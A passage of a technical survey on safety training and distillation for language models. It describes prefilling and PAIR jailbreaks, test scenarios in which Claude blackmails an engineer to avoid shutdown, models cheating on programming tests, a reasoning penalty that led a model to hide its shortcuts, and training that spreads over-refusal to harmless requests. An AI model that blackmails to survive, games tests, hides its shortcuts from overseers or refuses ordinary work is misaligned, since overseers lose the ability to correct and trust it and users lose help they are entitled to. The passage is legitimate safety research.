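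### Refusal in the first few tokens

A student can match the search on ordinary prompts and still lose its safe behavior easily. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training often works mainly by changing the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with words such as "I cannot", after which even a model without safety training tends to continue with a refusal. An attacker who gets the answer to start with "Sure, here is" can bypass most of what the model learned. Later fine-tuning can also undo the training by shifting the probabilities of those first few tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a training loss that limits how much fine-tuning can shift them.

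Imitating a search can easily produce this kind of shallow change. The divergence between the search and the starting model is a sum over token positions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_S}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose that half of the answers to the request for a false accusation start with "Dear" and become the letter, and the other half start with "I" and become refusals. A search that removes the letters and keeps the refusals in their old proportions changes only the probabilities of the first word. The first term of the sum is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and every later term is zero. A student can therefore copy the search perfectly by never starting with "Dear". Because no winning answer starts with "Dear", the training data contain no example of what to do after it.

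If an attacker supplies that word, the student has learned nothing that would stop it from writing the letter. Search still has a scorer, which evaluates the finished answer regardless of how it began. This is how best-of-N could weaken the prefilling attack in Qiu and colleagues' tests.

Safety training can reach deeper into a response if developers include answers that start badly and then recover, as STAR-S does with flawed reasoning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses preference training in stages instead. Across the tokens of 200 unsafe answers, this training produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO, and the average between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted prefilling attacks better. The result shows that shallowness depends on the training method, although suppressing known unsafe text doesn't guarantee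 a safe continuation.

The model may still detect that its answer is harmful after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and reads the model's internal state at that marker. As the answer gets longer, harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from this state. The difference is much weaker at the last word the model wrote, which may help explain why the model doesn't stop.

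### Running a model with less computation

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar split between recognizing harm and refusing in models run with less internal computation. Recurrent-depth models apply the same block of weights several times before predicting each token. Whoever runs such a model can choose the number of repetitions, or loops, and fewer loops require less computation. The experiment shows how reducing computation affects safety when the weights stay the same, though it does not involve distilling a search.

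The 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 77.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with its usual four loops and 69.2 percent with two. The share of harmful requests it gave real help with rose from 3.8 to 20.5 percent, so checking only the mathematics score would have missed most of the damage. The 2.6-billion-parameter version held up better at two loops, helping with 5.4 percent of harmful requests compared with 3.5 percent at four, but it helped with 34.4 percent at one loop.

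The models could still detect harm. After one loop, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using the smaller model's internal state almost as well as after four. The later loops added a direction in that state that leads to refusal. When Azizi and colleagues removed this direction from a related model at full depth, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95 to 13 percent.

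Ordinary models lost mathematics ability faster than refusal, the reverse of the pattern in looped models. Qwen3-1.7B, with two of its 28 layers removed, kept 63 percent of its mathematics ability and 89 percent of its capacity to refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Less computation therefore doesn't always weaken refusal first. Even among the three looped models with full results, refusal declined faster than mathematics by a statistically clear margin in only one.

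The study also tested whether adjusting the number of loops to each prompt could repair the damage. The looped models can stop early when further loops seem unnecessary, but they used almost the same number for harmful and harmless requests. At its earliest-stopping setting, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. An idealized rule that used the right number of loops for each prompt would have done better than full depth while averaging only 1.5 loops. A rule based only on whether a request was harmful gained little over a fixed number of loops, so the difficulty lies in predicting which individual prompts need more.

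Training did help. The researchers fine-tuned the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model on the same refusal data in three ways. One applied the training loss only to the last loop's output, another used a weighted mixture of all the loops, and the third picked a loop at random for each example.

| Training | Harmful requests helped, 2 loops | Harmless refused, 1 loop | Harmless refused, 2 loops | Harmless refused, 4 loops |
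|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 40.0% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| Last loop | 1.2% | 86.5% | 44.9% | 23.6% |
| Mixture of loops | 1.2% | 92.6% | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| Random loop | 1.2% | 58.5% | 27.5% | 17.6% |

All three versions stopped helping with nearly all harmful requests, and random-loop training did so with the fewest unnecessary refusals. It did not reduce mathematics accuracy at full depth. The one-loop model still refused more than half of harmless requests, so it would be of little use. On Huginn, a different model that runs up to 32 loops, random-loop training kept the rate of harmful help at or below 4 percent at every depth. With last-loop training, the rate reached 19.4 percent at four loops.

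For distillation, this suggests training the student under the conditions in which it will run. A developer who plans to use short reasoning or early stopping can't assume that safety learned with more computation will carry over.

### Reach beyond the training cases

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests how far safety training generalizes. The tests put the company's model, Claude, in fictional situations that give it an incentive to do wrong. In one, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which makes blackmail possible.

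The first attempt closely resembled distilling a filtered search. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts from situations similar to the tests, kept only those in which a language model judged that the assistant had behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent, even though every training example showed the right choice.

The next version combined this filtering with context distillation. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. With it, the model explained the ethical choice more fully in its answers, and training on those answers cut misbehavior to about 3 percent. Nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1 percent. But training on situations like the tests didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, so the low score mostly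 reflected better behavior in situations like the tests.

Training on a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, improved behavior more broadly. It matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehavior. The gain depended partly on the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, misbehavior rose to 19 percent.

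In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents looked nothing like the tests. The benefits of training on such documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior often works better than demonstrating it, though they say they don't fully understand why. If they are right, a student that imitates only the winning answers of a search is at a disadvantage, because the score used to pick those answers doesn't show what was wrong with the others.

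The problem persists. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Other recent results are more favorable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced an OpenAI finding that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improves behavior in new areas. They succeeded with one open model but got much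 weaker results with others. They attribute the weaker results mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. Broad generalization is therefore possible, but a good score on prompts similar to those in the training set is poor evidence of it.

### Search inside the model's own reasoning

Defenders of distillation can reply that a reasoning model can still search, because it can learn to write out several answers in its reasoning, compare them and choose one. Distillation then preserves the search procedure as well as its results, though the model has to generate some extra tokens.

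*Teaching Claude Why* includes an example of a trained model generating and judging alternatives without an outside program. Before training, models that chose blackmail often reasoned straight from their goal to the threat. After training on the advice data, a model in the same situation listed five options, including blackmail, raising concerns with management and accepting the shutdown. It worked through the objections to each and accepted the shutdown. A single example can't show that comparing the options caused the better choice.

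An important weakness of this internal search is that its candidates aren't independent. Best-of-20 draws its answers independently, so one can account for something the other nineteen missed. A model that lists five options writes each one after reading the earlier ones. If it has already treated the story about the surprise party as true, all five will probably be ways to find the cousin. The same model also judges the options, so a misunderstanding can affect both the options and the choice between them. Similarly, the model may need to detect a possible problem before it decides to think longer. External search still improved STAIR's safety after training on tree-search reasoning, so learning to reason hadn't made external search redundant.

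Some of the procedure may also move into computation that the model never writes down. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer may learn to carry out search steps across its layers. In their tests with a fixed number of parameters, networks with 8 or 16 layers played much better than those with 2 or 4, though 32 layers did no better than 16. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a student compares answers without writing them down, it saves the extra tokens, but developers can no longer read which alternatives it considered or why it rejected them.

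## What the trained model picks up besides safety

A student can match the search's safety and still learn unwanted behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests, cheating on programming tests, or no longer mentioning the shortcuts it takes. These are distortions, behaviors the student acquires even though the developers weren't selecting for them. They differ from losses, which are behaviors the developers did select for but the student fails to show.

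A short formula separates the two. Let $z(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as being a refusal, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w(y)=\pi_S(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the factor by which the search changes an answer's probability. If $\mathbb{E}_0$, $\mathbb{E}_S$ and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ are averages over the answers of the starting model, the search and the student, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[z]-\mathbb{E}_0[z] = \underbrace{\text{Cov}_0(w,z)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[z]-\mathbb{E}_S[z]}_{\text{training}}$$

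The first term is the covariance between having the trait and being favored by the search. In the earlier letter example, best-of-16 raises the share of answers that offer an alternative from 20 to 97 percent, so this term is 77 points. The second term is how the student differs from the search. A negative second term is a loss when the trait is safety, but for any other trait, either term can produce a distortion. More accurate imitation shrinks only the second term, so it can't remove a distortion that the search introduced.

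Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for the same question in reinforcement learning and measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Refusing is an easy way to score as safe, since a bare refusal contains nothing dangerous. Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of the time when a programmer asks how to kill a process, and the scorer rates refusals as slightly safer than helpful answers. Best-of-16 then returns a refusal 56 percent of the time, and a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same. Developers can prevent this by also scoring helpfulness, or by discarding refusals of harmless requests, as STAR-S did.

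Refusal can also spread to harmless wording when the search works as intended. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product as if they were real customers. Most of the wording is harmless, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training the model to refuse the request also links refusal to these harmless cues, which the paper calls refusal triggers.

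In a test of the idea, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed was then fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten requests before this training and all of them afterwards. When ordinary helpful examples were given 80 percent of the weight in training, it still refused 71 percent. The model refused less often when the rewritten request resembled the original more loosely, but it still refused 45 percent of the loosest paraphrases, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

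The ordinary examples came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions that rarely resemble harmful requests. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 of them with 248 rewritten requests and helpful answers. They also repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers.

| Training | Everyday requests refused | School mathematics refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
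|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning with Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning with matched requests | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with matched requests | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

The matched requests removed most of the damage on mathematics, but the fine-tuned model still refused more than before training on every harmless benchmark, according to the paper's figures (its text says the model refused less). The matched requests also made the model answer more harmful requests. Even with Alpaca, reinforcement learning hardly changed how the model handled everyday requests and mathematics, which suggests that much of the broad over-refusal came from imitating fixed refusals. On borderline requests, the choice of harmless data mattered more than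 the training method.

These figures are extreme partly because the starting model refused almost nothing and because the test counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can badly misjudge answers. But a safety search on harmful prompts also selects mostly refusals, so developers who train only on those answers recreate the condition in which the model refused every rewritten request. They need to include harmless prompts in the same batch, and these should closely resemble the harmful ones.

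### Approved answers with bad reasoning

Over-refusal has a visible source, since the training data are full of refusals, but a model can also pick up behavior that is absent from its training data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that a model cheated more after training on answers that contained no cheating.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. A correct solution fails that test, so a model can pass it only by cheating, with code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected wrong output. When they added an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, the model cheated 28 percent of the time.

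Next they drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and discarded any remaining cheating. Azarbal also checked much of the data by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the automated judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They fine-tuned the model on these in two ways, once with the instruction to pass the tests still in the prompt and once without it.

Training with the instruction in place reduced cheating, as expected. Training without it made the model cheat significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, almost as much as a model trained only on cheating answers with the instruction left in. A reader of the post pointed out that a model trained with the instruction can learn to cheat only when told to, which makes the similarity less striking.

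Azarbal and colleagues think the cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Of the reasoning traces in the training data, 50 percent mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified a test as wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noted the error, considered adding a special case to pass the test, and then wrote the correct function. Training with the instruction removed taught the model to think about passing the tests unprompted, and on new problems this sometimes led it to cheat.

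Among other models, the same data raised cheating in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, training without the instruction produced more cheating than training with it. This supports the explanation that the reasoning text transmits the cheating, since text about passing tests has the same meaning whichever model is trained on it. Azarbal and colleagues didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have been the most direct check. They also found the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that it explains why leading models cheat.

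The procedure is the same context distillation that STAR-S used, but with a bad instruction instead of a good one. The model kept the reasoning about tests, even though the researchers had filtered out every answer that acted on it. Something similar could happen if developers use a jailbreak to provoke difficult cases, keep the safe answers, and delete the jailbreak from the training prompt.

Azarbal and others later used the effect as a remedy called recontextualization. They generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then train the model on those answers with a more permissive prompt. The model therefore learns to behave well even when the prompt leaves room to misbehave.

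### Traits hidden in harmless data

A person reading Azarbal's training data could have noticed the talk of passing tests. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, the model picks up traits that a reader could not detect in the data.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers and commas. They then fine-tune a student model on the rest and ask for its favorite animal. The student names cats more often than before, although its fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor the word "cat".

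The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and some training has moved the teacher's by $\Delta$. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on the student's training data differ from the student's by $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs respond to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

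$$\Delta\cdot J^\top J\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The first training step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about, and it can give the student part of a teacher trait unrelated to the data. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs depend on its weights differently and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers one small step and a teacher with altered weights, so it applies only loosely to a teacher that has only been given an instruction.

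Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A Qwen student trained on digits from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32, and 10 percent at rank 512, compared with 9 percent before training. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They suggest that at some ranks the model can reproduce the teacher's slightly odd digits only by also acquiring the preference behind them.

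The prompt mattered just as much. At rank 32, the share fell from 50 to 13 percent when the researchers removed the standard system prompt used in the training data. Most of the effect came from the correction's influence at a single word of that prompt, the name "Qwen". A developer who tests a student under a different prompt could therefore miss a trait that users will encounter. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1. They couldn't examine OpenAI's models, where the effect is reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

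Favorite animals are a harmless test case. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, asked whether a weakened tendency to refuse passes to students in the same way. They subtracted the direction associated with refusal from a teacher's internal activations, at five strengths. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

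$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts. It works like retention, except that it measures how much harm the student keeps.

| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | $\tau$ | Llama 2 7B teacher | Llama 2 7B student | $\tau$ |
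|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Qwen students became less safe as soon as their teacher was noticeably weaker, but the Llama students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly everything. The Llama figure at the highest strength is less reliable because 19 percent of the teacher's outputs at that strength were degenerate text.

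The control students show that fine-tuning on harmless prompts did not cause the damage by itself. All the students were trained with a form of LoRA at rank 16, so it is unclear from Nief and colleagues' results whether full fine-tuning would transfer as much. Konig and colleagues also didn't try subtracting a random direction of the same size, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher has this effect. The answers were ordinary prose, in which a weakened teacher may visibly hedge less or start more eagerly, so some of the transfer could be imitation of style.

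In the simplest kind of best-of-N distillation, the starting model writes the answers itself. The teacher and student start with identical weights, so $\Delta$ is zero and the teacher has no hidden trait to pass on. When the answers come from a version that developers have prompted, steered or trained separately, as in many of the experiments described earlier, the student can pick up a hidden trait even if every answer has been checked and found harmless.

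### Penalizing the reasoning

One possible response to Azarbal's results is to score the written reasoning as well and reject traces that discuss cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar case at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon.

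According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause.

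If the 26 percent increase applies to the shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty therefore hid many more shortcuts than it removed. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

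The same thing can happen in distillation without an explicit penalty. If the scorer reads the reasoning and developers keep the highest-scoring examples, this selection favors harmful answers with innocent-looking reasoning over harmful answers with candid reasoning. In the formula at the start of this section, leaving the harm out of the reasoning has a positive covariance with being selected.

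Ignoring the reasoning lets bad habits through, but scoring it teaches the model to hide them. Azarbal acknowledged this dilemma when readers suggested training against a monitor of the reasoning. No answer in Azarbal's data cheated, so a filter on the reasoning could not have favored cheating that the reasoning didn't mention, whereas in Google's run the model was still cheating while the penalty applied. Filtering the reasoning is probably less dangerous when a reliable check has already removed the bad answers, but in safety training that check is a scorer that makes mistakes.

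### The cost to reasoning ability

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics and programming, a side effect researchers call the safety tax. For example, the student models that learned from o1-mini's answers to jailbreaks got worse at school mathematics.

The usual explanation is that the training text comes from people or a stronger model, so the student has to imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning. The ThinkSafe method avoids this by having the student write its own safe examples under an instruction to refuse. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this removes only part of the problem, because fine-tuning still makes the student copy every token of a fixed text, although only a few tokens determine whether it refuses.

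On 500 harmful prompts, adding a safety instruction changed a small Qwen model's next-token probabilities most in the first 10 tokens of the answer and much less after the first 30. The probabilities also changed strongly at particular words, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks that open a structured answer.

### On-policy self-distillation

Fu and colleagues' method, OPSA, concentrates training on these differences. The student answers a prompt $x$ without any instruction. A frozen copy of the starting model, which does have an instruction $c$, then supplies its probabilities at each position of the student's answer. Training minimizes

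$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

$c$ encourages refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Where the teacher and student already agree, the divergence is close to zero and the weights hardly change. In practice, the researchers used an equal mixture of this divergence and its reverse.

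The teacher is the same model as the student, so the method works only if the instruction makes a real difference. Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one:

$$\text{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{unsafe without } c \text{ and safe with } c \text{ on prompt } i\big]$$

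OPSA uses the instruction with the highest flip rate among 30 candidates. To check this measure, the paper trains each of three models once with each of three instructions, whose flip rates range from 9 to 78 percent. In all three models, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. This is a small test, though the chance of getting the right order in all three models by luck is only 1 in 216. The flip rate doesn't account for harmless prompts, so an instruction that made the teacher refuse everything would score very well. OPSA relies on the separate instruction for harmless prompts to counter this.

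The main test covered five reasoning models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. SafeChain trains on the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter teacher. All methods drew on the same collection of prompts and trained all of the weights. These are averages of the published results over the five models:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics, science and programming score |
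|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

On average, SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by 4.5 points, ThinkSafe by 3.5, and OPSA by 0.4. The drop was largest in the smallest model, where even OPSA lowered the score by almost 4 points. In the larger Qwen model, ThinkSafe lowered the score by less than 1 point, and the score after OPSA was higher than before training.

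After OPSA, the average over-refusal rate was still ten times the starting rate. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 21 percent of one set of harmless requests after OPSA, compared with 8 percent after ThinkSafe.

The comparison with ThinkSafe also doesn't isolate the benefit of training on the student's own text. OPSA gives feedback on every possible next token instead of a single example token, and it uses an instruction chosen for its flip rate. Either difference could account for part of the improvement.

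OPSA made the clearest gains against attacks that supply the first words of the answer, cutting their success rate to zero on two of the Qwen models and from 14.3 to 3.6 percent on the smaller DeepSeek model. This fits the method, which corrects the student after its own bad openings, a situation the shallow training described earlier never covers. Against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request after each failure, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Repeated attempts with different jailbreak templates also remained effective. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, templates written by people succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time, but at least one worked for 62 percent of the harmful behaviors.

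OPSA distills an instruction, which provides token probabilities without extra computation. Best-of-N doesn't provide these, so using the same loss with it would require the estimates described earlier.

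## Repeated rounds of expert iteration, self-rewarding and self-play

One round of distillation can at best make a model as safe as the search it imitates. A second round begins with the improved model, so the same search can reach answers that the original model almost never gave. Several research groups have repeated this cycle and measured safety along the way, and it usually rose. STAR-S, for example, was still improving in its third round. But later rounds often use harder prompts, and an outside model or classifier may supply part of what the trained model learns, so repetition isn't the only possible cause of the gains.

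### Tree search over reasoning steps

In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied expert iteration to safety using a tree search. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B to reason in separate steps before giving a final answer. The training data for this stage were step-by-step answers that GPT-4o wrote to almost 20,000 prompts, about half of them harmful. In later rounds, each model generated its own training data and judged its own answers.

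STAIR uses Monte Carlo tree search, with one reasoning step at each node of the tree. Starting from the prompt, the search moves down the tree by choosing the step with the highest value of

$$v + 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $v$ is the average reward of the answers reached through that step, $n$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to the step before it. The square root favors steps that the search has rarely tried. Suppose $N$ is 20. A step with an average reward of 1 and ten visits gets 1.82, while a step with an average of −0.5 and a single visit gets 2.10, so the search gives the apparently worse step another try.

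At the edge of the explored tree, the model writes four possible next steps, continues from one of them to a final answer, and rates that answer. The search runs up to 200 such passes per prompt.

The model rates each final answer for both safety and helpfulness. It labels the answer safe ($S=1$) or unsafe ($S=-1$), and it gives a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to a number $H$ between −1 and 1. The reward is

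$$R = S\cdot H + 2S$$

For the letter that falsely accuses a neighbor of theft, the ratings might be:

| Answer | $S$ | $H$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal with a useful alternative | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A vague, unusable letter | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A complete, convincing letter | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Every safe answer earns at least 1 and every unsafe answer at most −1, so helpfulness can never make up for harm. More helpful unsafe answers earn less, because a convincing letter does more damage than a vague one. On a harmless request, a refusal earns 1 and a good answer 3, which discourages over-refusal. These rewards depend on the safety label being correct. If the model mistakes the complete letter for a safe answer, the letter earns 3, more than either refusal.

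The finished tree supplies preference pairs. Suppose the user says the letter is a prop for a play but gives the neighbor's real name and employer. In one possible reasoning step, the model notes that someone could actually send this letter. All four answers that follow are bare refusals, so the step's average reward is 1. In another, the model reasons that a prop should look convincing. Three of the four answers that follow are complete letters and one is a bare refusal, so that step's average is −2. Both steps continue the same earlier reasoning, so they form a pair. Zhang and colleagues keep a pair only if the gap between the two averages is large enough and the better step's average is high enough.

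DPO then trains the model to prefer the winning step over the losing one, given the prompt and the shared reasoning. This identifies where the reasoning went wrong, which comparing two complete answers doesn't do.

Passing the final reward back up the tree lowers the value of a sound early step if the model later draws a bad conclusion from it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, avoid this in a similar system for models that also read images. GPT-4o rates the safety of each step separately, and only the helpfulness ratings pass back up the tree. An accurate description of an image therefore keeps its safety rating even if the model goes on to misuse it. The drawback is that a harmless-looking step that regularly leads to harm also keeps its safety rating.

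### Three rounds of STAIR

Each round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones. Zhang and colleagues added jailbreak prompts only in the second and third rounds. They tested the models on StrongREJECT requests disguised by two strong jailbreak methods, PAIR and PAP, and subtracted the harmfulness score from 1, so a higher score means safer responses. WildChat contains toxic requests from real conversations. InfoFlow tests judgments about privacy, and its score is a correlation.

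| Stage | Jailbreak prompts added | Llama, StrongREJECT | Qwen, StrongREJECT | Llama, WildChat refusals | Llama, InfoFlow | Qwen, InfoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.405 | 0.381 | 47.9% | 0.423 | 0.722 |
| After warm-up | 0 | 0.654 | 0.736 | 50.7% | 0.788 | 0.822 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 0.696 | 0.761 | 58.0% | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| Round 2 | 1,000 | 0.797 | 0.814 | 69.0% | 0.770 | 0.865 |
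| Round 3 | 2,000 | 0.880 | 0.849 | 69.9% | 0.740 | 0.764 |

Both models became safer in every round. GPT-4o graded the StrongREJECT answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on the models' own judgment. Llama also kept its general abilities. Between the warm-up and the third round, its score on school mathematics rose from 86.1 to 87.6 percent, and its win rate against GPT-4 on everyday instructions rose from 31 to 39 percent.

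However, the warm-up accounts for about half of Llama's total gain on StrongREJECT and three-quarters of Qwen's. GPT-4o wrote the warm-up data, so much of the improvement came from a stronger teacher rather than from the models' own search.

The privacy scores fell in the last round, though they stayed above those of the original models. Zhang and colleagues attribute another method's very low privacy score to its refusing harmless questions about personal information, and the same may have happened here on a smaller scale. The safety tests can't confirm this because they used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, not the safe ones that measure over-refusal.

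Search still helped after the third round. The researchers trained a process reward model on pairs from all three rounds' trees and used it to guide a beam search. This raised Llama's score from 0.880 to 0.939, which roughly halved the remaining harmfulness. Before this search, most of the harm came from PAIR's repeated rewording, against which the trained model scored only 0.792, compared with 0.968 against PAP.

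### What the repetition contributed

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the Llama model, changing one part of the method at a time. The last column is the win rate against GPT-4.

| Training after the warm-up | StrongREJECT | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 85.5% | 31.2% |
| One round, imitating the best full answers | 0.622 | 87.0% | 28.1% |
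| One round, preferences between full answers | 0.666 | 92.5% | 32.9% |
| One round, preferences between steps | 0.696 | 94.0% | 34.5% |
| First round's data, three times as many passes | 0.675 | 97.5% | 37.3% |
| All prompts in a single round | 0.734 | 90.0% | 37.0% |
| Three rounds | 0.880 | 99.0% | 38.7% |

Training the model to imitate the search's best full answers, the simplest form of distillation, made it less resistant to jailbreaks. Preference training on data from the same search trees made it more resistant, and pairs of steps worked better than pairs of full answers. The three one-round versions used equal numbers of training examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that imitating the best answers gives the model only a weak signal about remaining harm. But the differences between these versions are only about 0.03 each, and the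 published scores have no margins of error.

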